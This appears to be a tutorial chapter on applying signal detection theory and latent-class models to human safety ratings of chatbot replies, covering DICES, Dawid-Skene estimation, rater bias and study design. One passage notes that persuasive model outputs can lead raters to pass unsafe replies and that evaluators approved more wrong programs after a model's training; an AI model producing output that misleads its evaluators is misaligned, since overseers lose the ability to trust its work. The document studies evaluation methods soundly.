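Anchor items only help if someone can say which outputs are harmful. The severity measures that Mishra and colleagues proposed also need reference labels. When people dispute the labels, counting hits and false alarms requires choosing whose labels to treat as correct. Statisticians can still estimate each rater's threshold from the pattern of agreement between raters, but only under assumptions that may well not hold for safety ratings.

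### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two collections of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger collection, 173 raters in the US and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller one, 123 raters in the US each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of them for poor work, such as rushing or rating every conversation the same way. That leaves 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets.

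Raters of the smaller set answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The single-"yes" rule magnifies small differences between raters. A rater who wrongly says "yes" to 1% of such questions, independently each time, would call 15% of harmless replies unsafe, while one who does so for 2% would call 28% unsafe.

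A safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the labels. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label in 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If half were unsafe by the expert's label, the majority had a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, so d′ was about 1.2 and c about 0.8. The crowd was therefore much more inclined than the expert to say "safe", but we can't tell from these figures who was right.

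### Estimating labels and raters together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on errors in patients' records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method estimates the labels and the raters' error rates in turn:

1. Guess how likely each item is to be unsafe, for example from the share of raters who called it unsafe.
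2. Treat these guesses as labels and calculate each rater's H and F. An item with a 67% chance of being unsafe counts as two-thirds of an unsafe item and one-third of a safe one.
3. Use the raters' H and F to update the chance that each item is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ines rate six replies:

| Reply | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Starting guess | After one round |
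|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 67% | 71% |
| 4 | safe | safe | unsafe | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | 33% | 17% |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 7% |

The starting guesses add up to three unsafe replies and three safe ones. Gita flagged replies 1, 2 and 3, so her rates are

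**H = (1 + 0.67 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.78**

**F = (0 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.22**

The same sums for the others give:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Hugo | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Ines | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

To update a reply, we start from the odds that any reply is unsafe, here 3 to 3, or 1. We multiply by H/F for each rater who said "unsafe" and by (1 − H)/(1 − F) for each who said "safe". For reply 2:

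**odds = 1 × (0.78/0.22) × (0.56/0.11) × (0.22/0.44) = 3.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 8.75**

Odds of 8.75 to 1 are about a 90% chance. Replies 2 and 3 each had two votes for "unsafe", but reply 2 now looks more likely to be unsafe, because a flag from Hugo, who rarely flags anything, is stronger evidence than one from Ines.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", meaning that each round fits the ratings at least as well as the last, but it may still settle on a bad answer. If we continue with these six replies, the chance for reply 3 eventually falls towards zero. Hugo ends up with a perfect record, and Ines with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 75%. Six replies are far too few to support such conclusions. DICES has 350 conversations and 104 raters, so luck matters much less there.

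### From error rates to thresholds

Lawrence DeCarlo combined this approach with signal detection theory to study people who score written exam answers. *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2008) applies the model to data from the testing company ETS.

 

Every item belongs to a true class that nobody observes. Each rater has a discrimination d and a set of thresholds t, one for each step of the scale. With η standing for the class (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe),

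**P(score of k or lower) = Φ(tₖ − d × η)**

A yes/no rater has one threshold, so F = Φ(−t) and H = Φ(d − t), just as when the labels are known. DICES raters could also say "unsure", which gives them two thresholds. With d = 1.5 and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, a rater would call 21% of safe conversations unsafe and 10% "unsure". The same rater would call 76% of unsafe conversations unsafe and 8% "unsure".

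Using thresholds also leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. On a scale with five scores and five true classes, Dawid and Skene's model has 20 error rates per rater, while DeCarlo's has four thresholds and one d. DeCarlo's model has fewer because it assumes that a rater separates every pair of neighbouring classes equally well. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops that assumption. This would suit a safety rater who easily tells harmless replies from mildly harmful ones but struggles to tell harmful replies from more harmful ones.

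### What makes the estimates possible

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values would fit an unlimited amount of data. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew whether Dawid and Skene's model was identifiable when they proposed it.

Counting the unknowns suggests that estimating the model takes at least three yes/no raters. Two raters produce four patterns of verdicts, and so three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: two hit rates, two false-alarm rates and the base rate p. With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

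The algebra shows where the information comes from. Let C₁₂ be the share of items that raters 1 and 2 both flag, minus the share we would expect if their flags were unrelated. If the raters make independent mistakes within each class, then

**C₁₂ = p(1 − p)(H₁ − F₁)(H₂ − F₂)**

Combining the three pairs isolates one rater:

**C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃ = p(1 − p)(H₁ − F₁)²**

We can estimate how well each rater discriminates from the agreement within each of the three pairs, up to a factor that all three raters share. The frequency of three-way agreement determines that factor. If rater 2 or 3 is guessing, their covariance C₂₃ is zero and the method fails. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states that, in general, at least three raters must label enough of the same items, and none of their tables of error rates may be singular. For a yes/no rater, the hit rate H must differ from the false-alarm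 rate F.

Because the last formula contains a square, swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout fits the ratings equally well, but it turns every good rater into one who is reliably wrong. Analysts choose between the two interpretations by assuming that most raters do better than chance. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes software that starts from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time. This assumption carries about as much weight as eight earlier ratings.

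### Shared errors look like truth

These formulas assume that all agreement beyond chance comes from the true class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality.

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and half contain rude words, with no connection between the two. Every rater ignores harm and flags 90% of the rude replies and 10% of the polite ones. Dawid and Skene's method would find two clear classes and give every rater a d′ of 2.6. But the classes would be "rude" and "polite", and the raters' real d′ for harm is zero.

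High agreement is therefore poor evidence of discrimination. The next table compares three pairs of raters, again with half of the replies unsafe. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Pair of raters | d′ for harm | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag 5% of replies at random | 0 | 91% | 0 |
| Both react to rude words | 0 | 82% | 0.64 |
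| Both recognise harm, one flags readily (c = −0.8), one reluctantly (c = 0.8) | 2.0 | 57% | 0.26 |

The only pair of raters who can recognise harm has the lowest agreement. Kappa can be used to identify the pair who rate at random, but it is higher for the pair who react to rude words than for the pair who recognise harm.

A persuasive output can lead usually reliable raters to make the same mistake. Suppose half of all replies are unsafe and five raters each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, but one unsafe reply in ten is so well written that all of them pass it. When all five say "safe", a statistical model that treats their errors as independent estimates the chance of harm at about 0.1%, but the real figure is 23%. With ten raters, the model's estimate drops to one in a million while the real figure rises to 48%, because the raters unanimously pass fewer safe replies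 but still pass every persuasive unsafe one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong programs after the AI model's training, so this kind of error is a realistic worry for models trained on human approval.

With four raters, there are 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, so we can test whether the raters' mistakes are independent. An excess of unanimous "safe" verdicts might reveal the persuasive replies as a separate group, but not that they are harmful. The rude-word raters would pass the test because their mistakes are independent once we know which replies are rude, so we could identify these raters only with labels from outside the panel.

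The method can also fail when its assumptions hold. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested a version for medical images, where raters mark which points belong to a structure such as a tumour. In simulations with a known truth, 95% of random starting guesses led to an inferior solution. When the structure covered 5% of the image, the method scored 0.28 on a measure of overlap with the truth, compared with 0.84 for a simple majority vote. Harmful outputs are often rare too, which is a reason for caution, although safety datasets don't have the vast numbers of obvious background points found in images. With seven or more raters, the estimated labels were almost identical to those produced by a cut-off on the share of votes. For a panel as large as that of DICES, such a model would probably be useful mainly for learning about the raters.

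### How much groups differ

One DICES conversation shows how much a label can depend on who the raters are. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. A majority vote would label it unsafe 63% of the time with three randomly chosen raters, 78% with three Black raters, and 30% with three White raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so such a gap isn't typical.

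Across both DICES collections, Homan and colleagues found no clear differences between most racial and ethnic groups once they controlled for other characteristics. They did find differences when they looked at combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. For example, East Asian women were less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely.

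Groups also differed in how strongly they responded to severity. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, it rose by only 11 points. A rise from 20% to 53% corresponds to a d′ of 0.92, but so does a rise from 2% to 13%, so a group that is equally sensitive to severity but more reluctant to flag anything could also show a rise of only 11 points. Homan and colleagues' model avoids this problem by working on the underlying scale of evidence. It gives a 99% probability that Indigenous raters responded more strongly, though only ten raters were Indigenous.

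Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared how three pools of US raters judged 25,500 online comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ and the third was a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. A third of the comments came from a sample that mentioned African Americans, a third from one that mentioned LGBTQ people and a third from one that mentioned neither.

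On average, the pools had nearly the same thresholds. The LGBTQ pool's threshold for "toxic" was about 0.03 standard deviations lower than the control pool's, and the African American pool's did not differ significantly from the control pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the African American pool's threshold was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. Both figures are converted from odds ratios.

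The LGBTQ and control pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.5% of comments, and the African American and control pools differed this much on almost the same share. The disagreements went in both directions. All five LGBTQ raters found a comment that called homosexuality a deviation toxic, while no control rater did. Four of five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, objected to a comment expressing fear for gay relatives. Correcting each pool for its average threshold would not remove these disagreements, because the pools rank the comments differently.

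Some of the disagreement must be chance. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 1, two pools of five people with identical views would differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments. The study had no second control pool to show how much disagreement to expect by chance. Goyal and colleagues also stress that 71% of the high-disagreement comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched. That 71% is only slightly more than we would expect, because about two-thirds of all the comments came from the identity samples.

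Results from models trained on each pool's ratings also suggest real differences between the pools. On HateCheck, a test for hate-speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's model had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. On a set of ordinary comments, the order reversed. A difference in thresholds alone wouldn't change the AUC, so unless the gaps came from chance in training, the models had learned to rank comments differently. Each test also has its own reference labels, so the best model may be the one whose raters agree most with the people who wrote those labels.

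### Errors to correct or views to represent

In exam scoring, a difference in thresholds between markers is an error because a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marks the paper. DeCarlo's model can identify a harsh marker. The same argument applies to safety ratings when the question is whether a reply breaks a written rule. If one rater needs much more evidence than another before reporting a violation, a company has good reason to retrain that rater or adjust for the difference.

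Aroyo and colleagues deliberately use the word "diversity" instead of "bias", and argue that differences between raters may be crucial to how well a system works for real people. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the targets of abuse should help decide what counts as toxic. On this view, a model that assumes each item has one true class gives the wrong answer even if its statistics are correct.

The model can turn a moral view into an error. Suppose everyone on a panel flags 90% of the replies they consider unsafe and 10% of the rest. A minority also considers a reply unsafe if the chatbot changes the subject instead of challenging a hateful remark, which happens in a fifth of the replies that the majority considers safe. The model adopts the majority's classification, so the minority's false-alarm rate rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Their d′ drops from 2.6 to 1.9 and their c from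 0 to −0.3. They apply their standard as reliably as everyone else, but appear less able and more biased.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for such differences in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Raters also highlighted the words that led them to their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. This suggests that they noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for hate speech.

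Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters per post, they can't distinguish different thresholds from noise. That is true of any single post, but 106 of the raters each labelled at least 50 training posts. Fitting a model like DeCarlo's to those labels could show whether the same raters were consistently strict, as they should be if the disagreement reflects stable thresholds. But a stable threshold could still reflect either a moral view or a habitual misunderstanding.

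Oesterling and colleagues found both misreadings of the task and defensible disagreements in DICES. They fitted simple rules that predict each rater's verdicts from the content of the conversation, then compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters misunderstood the task and flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject, which was defensible because the instructions didn't clearly address such replies. A threshold estimate alone would show only that both groups flagged more than the experts did. And if most of a panel misread the task in the same way, Dawid and Skene's method would treat the misreading as the truth.

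Whether to correct a difference between raters should therefore depend on their reasons. Estimating a "true" label cannot settle whether a chatbot may politely ignore a hateful remark.

One alternative is to predict each person's rating instead of a single label, as *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) does using raters' demographic data. This keeps minority views visible, but a developer must still decide how to weigh the predictions before a chatbot can act on them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding underrepresented groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. Adding rules this way can only increase the number of flagged replies. If five groups' rules each independently flagged 10% of harmless replies, the combined rules would flag 41% of them.

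## Designing and analysing a rater study

Suppose a company wants to know how well its raters spot flawed AI answers, and it has reference labels that it is willing to defend. It should settle six things before anyone rates anything:

1. Define the signal (here the flawed answers), the verdict that counts as a "yes" and the source of the reference labels. Finish the labels before the ratings arrive, so that nobody can adjust them to fit.
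2. Include flawed and sound answers in roughly equal numbers, with enough of each for a useful estimate.
3. Choose a response format. Yes/no verdicts are closest to a reviewer's ordinary work. A forced choice measures discrimination but can't show how readily raters would flag an answer. Confidence ratings give both d′ and c and also test the bell-curve model, so they are usually the best choice.
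4. Mix anchor items into every batch.
5. Give all raters the same instructions, including the share of flawed answers and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.
6. Fix the analysis in advance, and report H, F, d′ and c with confidence intervals.

Raters who don't know how bad each kind of error is will guess, and their guesses will show up as response bias. For a rater with a d′ of 1.37, believing that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm lowers the best c by (ln 4)/1.37, or about 1.0. Believing that 80% of the answers are flawed, rather than 50%, lowers it by the same amount. Landy shows that the two effects add up, so we can't tell from c alone which belief a rater holds.

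Choosing the analysis before seeing the results matters even when the measures nearly agree. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgments. Percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, presumably in part because such experiments typically use equal numbers of lies and truths. But different analyses of the same data could give inconsistent findings, so a researcher who had already seen the results could choose the analysis that gave the more convenient conclusion.

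### Where to put the anchors

Borderline anchors can reveal a shift in raters' criterion with far fewer judgments than obvious ones. If the criterion drops by 0.3 standard deviations, raters who used to flag a borderline anchor 50% of the time will flag it 62% of the time, while their flag rate for an obvious anchor will rise only from 98% to 99%. Detecting the first change with 80% probability takes about 270 anchor judgments per batch, for example 10 anchors for each of 27 raters, while detecting the second takes about 2,000.

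Anchors should look like ordinary items, and they should appear at random points in the batch because raters' standards may also drift within it. A rater who recognises an anchor may just repeat an earlier verdict, which would hide any drift. One solution is to prepare 40 anchors for four batches and give each rater a different 10 each time. The panel then judges all 40 in every batch, but no rater sees the same anchor twice.

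### How precise d′ is

A rater's d′ is an estimate from a limited number of items. The usual formula for its variance dates from 1967 and comes from Gourevitch and Galanter. With n₁ signal items and n₂ noise items,

**Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/[n₁φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[n₂φ(z(F))²]**

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Each term is the variance of an ordinary percentage divided by the square of that height, which converts it to the scale of z-scores. For a rater with H = 0.80 and F = 0.30 on 50 items of each kind:

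- z(H) is 0.842 and the curve's height there is 0.280, so the first term is 0.16/(50 × 0.280²) = 0.041.
- z(F) is −0.524 and the height is 0.348, so the second term is 0.21/(50 × 0.348²) = 0.035.

The variance is about 0.076 and the standard error is its square root, 0.275. The rater's d′ is 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.90. The estimate of c is −0.16, and its standard error is half as large, which gives an interval of −0.43 to 0.11. After 100 judgments, we know that this rater can spot flaws, but we don't know the direction of any bias.

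This is a serious problem for companies that rank their raters. If 20 raters all had a true d′ of 1.37, the highest estimate would be about 1.9 and the lowest about 0.85 by chance, so rewarding the first rater and dismissing the second would achieve nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between two raters, the company would need each of them to judge about 240 items of each kind.

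An uneven split wastes judgments. With 10 flawed answers and 90 sound ones, the standard error would be 0.47 instead of 0.275, because the estimate of H would depend on only 10 answers.

Tan and Pizlo point out in their lecture notes that this formula gives a lower bound on the real uncertainty, because it counts only sampling error and leaves out other sources, such as a rater being tired that day. However, Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated 100,000 raters in each of 72 conditions and found that the formula sometimes severely overestimates the sampling variance. They recommend a method by Jeff Miller, which calculates z for every possible number of hits and weights each value by its probability.

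The usual variance formula and Miller's method give very different results when a rate is close to 0 or 1 and there are few items. For 19 hits out of 20, the usual formula gives z(H) a variance of 0.22, while Miller's method gives about 0.09.

### Perfect scores

When a rater flags all 50 flawed answers, H is 1 and needs a correction. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each of the four boxes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections):

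**H = (hits + 0.5)/(n₁ + 1)**

**F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(n₂ + 1)**

For 50 hits out of 50, H becomes 50.5/51, or 0.990, and z(H) is 2.33. The correction applies to every rater, including those without extreme scores. For the rater with 40 hits and 15 false alarms, it lowers d′ only from 1.37 to 1.33.

A common alternative changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2n) and 1 − 1/(2n). Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared it with the log-linear correction in simulations. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d′ slightly, whereas the alternative could underestimate or overestimate it. Both did badly when raters said "yes" to nearly everything. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average d′ of 0.56.

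Suero and colleagues still prefer the alternative, because it leaves most data unchanged and because a later critic considered the criteria in Hautus's simulations unrealistically extreme. The choice of correction matters little with 50 items of each kind and ordinary scores. With five of each, the correction largely determines a high score, since even a perfect rater gets a d′ of only 2.8.

### Unequal spread and "not sure" answers

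Flawed answers probably vary more than sound ones in how suspicious they look, because some mistakes are glaring and others are almost invisible. The curve for flawed answers is then wider, and a rater's d′ changes with the criterion. Suppose the evidence from sound answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence from flawed answers has a mean μ of 1.5 and a standard deviation s of 1.5:

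| Rater's criterion | H | F | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (1.5) | 50% | 7% | 1.50 |
| Middling (0.5) | 75% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Lax (−0.5) | 91% | 69% | 0.83 |

All three rows describe the same ability. If a warning about AI errors moved raters from the first row to the last, it would wrongly appear in a yes/no study to have nearly halved their discrimination.

Confidence ratings can expose the problem. For a criterion at k, z(F) is −k and z(H) is (μ − k)/s, so

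**z(H) = μ/s + (1/s) × z(F)**

The ROC curve plotted in z-scores is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1/s, which is 0.67 here and would be 1 if the widths were equal. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes a replacement for d′ that doesn't depend on the rater's criterion. It is taken from the point where misses and false alarms are equally common, and it equals 2μ/(1 + s), or 1.2 in this example. The AUC would also be a good choice, as it is 0.80 for all three criteria. In Kornbrot's reanalysis of four people's judgments of line length, measures based on area were the most consistent.

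Ratings also reduce the need for corrections. If no rater gave a sound answer the highest grade, the analyst can merge that grade with the one below, as Hautus suggests.

Analysts should treat a "not sure" option as the middle grade on a three-point scale. Suppose a rater judges 100 flawed answers and marks 50 as "flawed", 30 as "not sure" and 20 as "sound". Of 100 sound answers, the same rater marks 20 as "flawed", 30 as "not sure" and 50 as "sound".

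| Treatment of "not sure" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as "flawed" | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Counts as "sound" | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Left out | 71% | 29% | 1.13 | 0 |

Leaving out the "not sure" answers raises d′ by a third, because it removes the items that the rater found hardest. A rater who uses the option often therefore looks better than an equally able one who always commits to an answer. This didn't happen in the study of unannounced AI teammates, because participants could hardly tell AI from people.

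### Pooling raters

Pooling raters' verdicts to calculate a single d′ underestimates their discrimination if they have different criteria, as they probably did in the two-party Turing test. For example, if two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of +1, the first has an H of 98% and an F of 50%, and the second has an H of 50% and an F of 2%. Their pooled verdicts have an H of 74% and an F of 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.28.

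Calculating d′ for each rater and averaging the results avoids this, but each score is noisy and many need a correction. It also ignores how the results might differ with other items. In lie detection, for example, some people seem dishonest even when they tell the truth, and a few liars are so transparent that they may account for much of the average success rate. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, therefore recommend a model that includes differences between raters and between items.

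### Reading a multilevel model

Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, explains such a model using speed dating, where each person judges several partners and several people judge each partner. Raters and AI answers have the same structure. The model is a probit regression, which means that it uses Φ to turn a sum into a probability:

**P(yes) = Φ(α + β × signal + u + w × signal + v)**

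Each rater has a u, their general readiness to say "yes", and a w, how much better or worse than average they are at discriminating. Each item has a v, how much more or less suspicious it looks than others of its kind. The software estimates how much u, w and v vary, and α and β describe a typical rater and item.

How to read α and β depends on how the analyst codes the signal. For the rater with H = 0.80 and F = 0.30, the two usual codings give:

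| Coding of sound and flawed answers | α | β | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ and +½ | 0.16 | 1.37 | β = 1.37 | −α = −0.16 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.52 | 1.37 | β = 1.37 | −(α + β/2) = −0.16 |

If the signal is coded as 0 and 1, α is z(F), which people often mistake for the bias. It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing two groups. Let γ be the coefficient for the second group and δ the coefficient for the interaction between group and signal. The difference in d′ is δ, but the difference in c is −γ − δ/2. In the training study with super-recognisers, for example, γ would be close to zero and δ about 0.7, which accounts for the drop in c of about 0.35. Coding the signal as −½ and +½ is safer because the difference in c is then just −γ.

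The model needs no correction for perfect scores, because it estimates each rater's d′ partly from the other raters' results. A rater who caught all 10 flawed answers gets a high but finite d′. This also makes individual scores less extreme, which a company needs when its tests are short.

Including items in the model often widens the confidence interval considerably, but the result better reflects the real uncertainty. Zloteanu and Vuorre fitted the model to simulated data based on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judged 40 videos. They estimated d′ at 0.00, with an interval of −0.35 to 0.38. Applying the simple variance formula to all 4,240 judgments would have given a margin of only about 0.08, because that formula assumes the same people and videos would appear in every future study.

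The model's d′ may also be larger than one calculated from H and F, even for a single rater. The model's d′ measures the distance between the curves relative to how much a rater's impression of one item varies, whereas the d′ from H and F also includes the variation between items. If v has a standard deviation of σ, dividing β by √(1 + σ²) converts it to the scale of the d′ from H and F. With σ = 0.75, a β of 1.71 corresponds to a d′ of 1.37. The smaller figure is the right one for predicting how many errors a rater will catch among new answers.

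Samara recommends simulating a study before running it. In one simulated design, 10 judgments from each of 40 people were enough to estimate α with a standard error below 0.15. That sample size is only a starting point for planning, because estimating a difference in d′ between groups takes more data. Samara's example report gives the base rate, H, F, d′ and c with intervals, and lists the rater and item effects in the model.

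### Checking that bias moves only the criterion

All of this assumes that d′ measures discrimination in the task at hand. Kornbrot describes a direct way to test this by changing raters' incentives while keeping the raters and items the same. If the model fits, c should change but d′ should not.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran a test of this kind on language models in November 2026. Six open-weight models, each tested before and after assistant training, judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Laubrock changed the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%, and separately reversed the order of the two answers. Laubrock estimated d′ from the AUC of the models' preferences between the two answers, so the estimate didn't depend on a cut-off.

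| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the answers | 0.78 | 0.16 |

These averages ignore the direction of the change. Raising the stated share moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. In the 14 comparisons without any such ceiling, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three.

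The criterion changed more than d′, but the change in d′ was still statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons, when chance would produce about four. A change of 0.14 is large enough to matter in a study whose main finding was that training as an assistant lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. Laubrock therefore averaged d′ over both answer orders and compared models only on identical prompts.

The stated share can change d′ if it affects some texts more than others. An ideal judge would add the same amount, ln 16 or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text, which would leave the ranking of the texts and the AUC unchanged. Before assistant training, the models added 6% to 51% of that amount, and the shift was nearly the same for every text. After training, five of the six models added 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the shift varied considerably between texts.

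A company could run the same check on people without misleading them. Two randomly chosen halves of the panel would judge the same 100 test answers, but one half would see them among mostly flawed answers and the other among mostly sound ones. The company would tell each half the true base rate of flawed answers in its set and analyse only the judgments of the 100 shared answers. According to Kornbrot, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but less than they should.

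If d′ changes too, unequal spread is an obvious possible cause, and the slope of the ROC curve can confirm it. If d′ doesn't change significantly, the company can conclude that it stayed the same only if the confidence interval is narrow. With a single rater and 50 items of each kind in both conditions, the company could easily miss a change in d′ of 0.7.

### Preference votes and equivalent pairs

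Many companies ask raters which of two answers they prefer, and these votes usually have no reference label. Pairs of equivalent answers that differ only in wording can serve as noise items, and pairs with a real difference as signal items. Stating a preference then counts as a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of equivalent pairs for which a rater states one. This works only if raters can answer "no real difference", since otherwise the false-alarm rate is always 100%.

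*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, April 2026) provides data that we can analyse in this way, although its 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 instead of voting. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, such as a request for pupils' personal details compared with a question about how a school records grades.

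If a gap of more than 15 points counts as a preference, annotators expressed one for 34.9% of the pairs of different prompts and 29.2% of the pairs of equivalent prompts, which gives a d′ of only 0.16. But 77% of the large gaps between different prompts were in the expected direction, so annotators noticed more than the d′ reflects. An analysis of preferences should report their direction as well as their frequency.

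Three equivalent pairs are also too few. The false-alarm rate was 11% for two harmless questions about the bank Goldman Sachs and 42% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the reactor prompts as identical in content, yet annotators rated one 80 on average and the other 65. The annotators may have been reacting to alarming words, or they may have seen a real difference. Without that pair, the false-alarm rate F falls to 23% and d′ rises to 0.35. A study should therefore use dozens of pairs and have other people confirm that they are equivalent. Showing a rater the same item again after a few days avoids the question of whether two items are equivalent. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

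Consistency alone is a poor reason to keep a rater. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent ones gave ratings about 13 points higher. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. However, someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent but can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ratings near the top of the scale also leave less room for large gaps between ratings. Before removing anyone, a company should check how they respond to pairs with a real difference.

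Preferences for a position are easy to estimate by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose raters choose answer A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. If q is the advantage of A and b the advantage of coming first, both in z-scores, then

**q + b = z(0.80) = 0.84**

**q − b = z(0.60) = 0.25**

So q is 0.55 and b is 0.29. Without the effect of position, raters would choose A 71% of the time, and with two equally good answers they would choose the first 62% of the time. A study can test the 62% prediction by including pairs of equally good answers.

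Length needs a different approach because a longer answer may be better. Researchers can pad an answer with words that add no information, then show raters both versions in random order. If raters choose the padded version 65% of the time, their preference for length is z(0.65), or 0.39, for that amount of padding. A probit regression can then estimate the effects of position, length and quality together across all the pairs.

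Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring order consistency, the share of pairs for which a rater chooses the same answer after the order is swapped. A rater who always chooses the first answer scores 0%, and one who guesses scores about 50%. Swapping the order can't reveal a preference for length, though, because a rater who always chooses the longer answer scores 100%.
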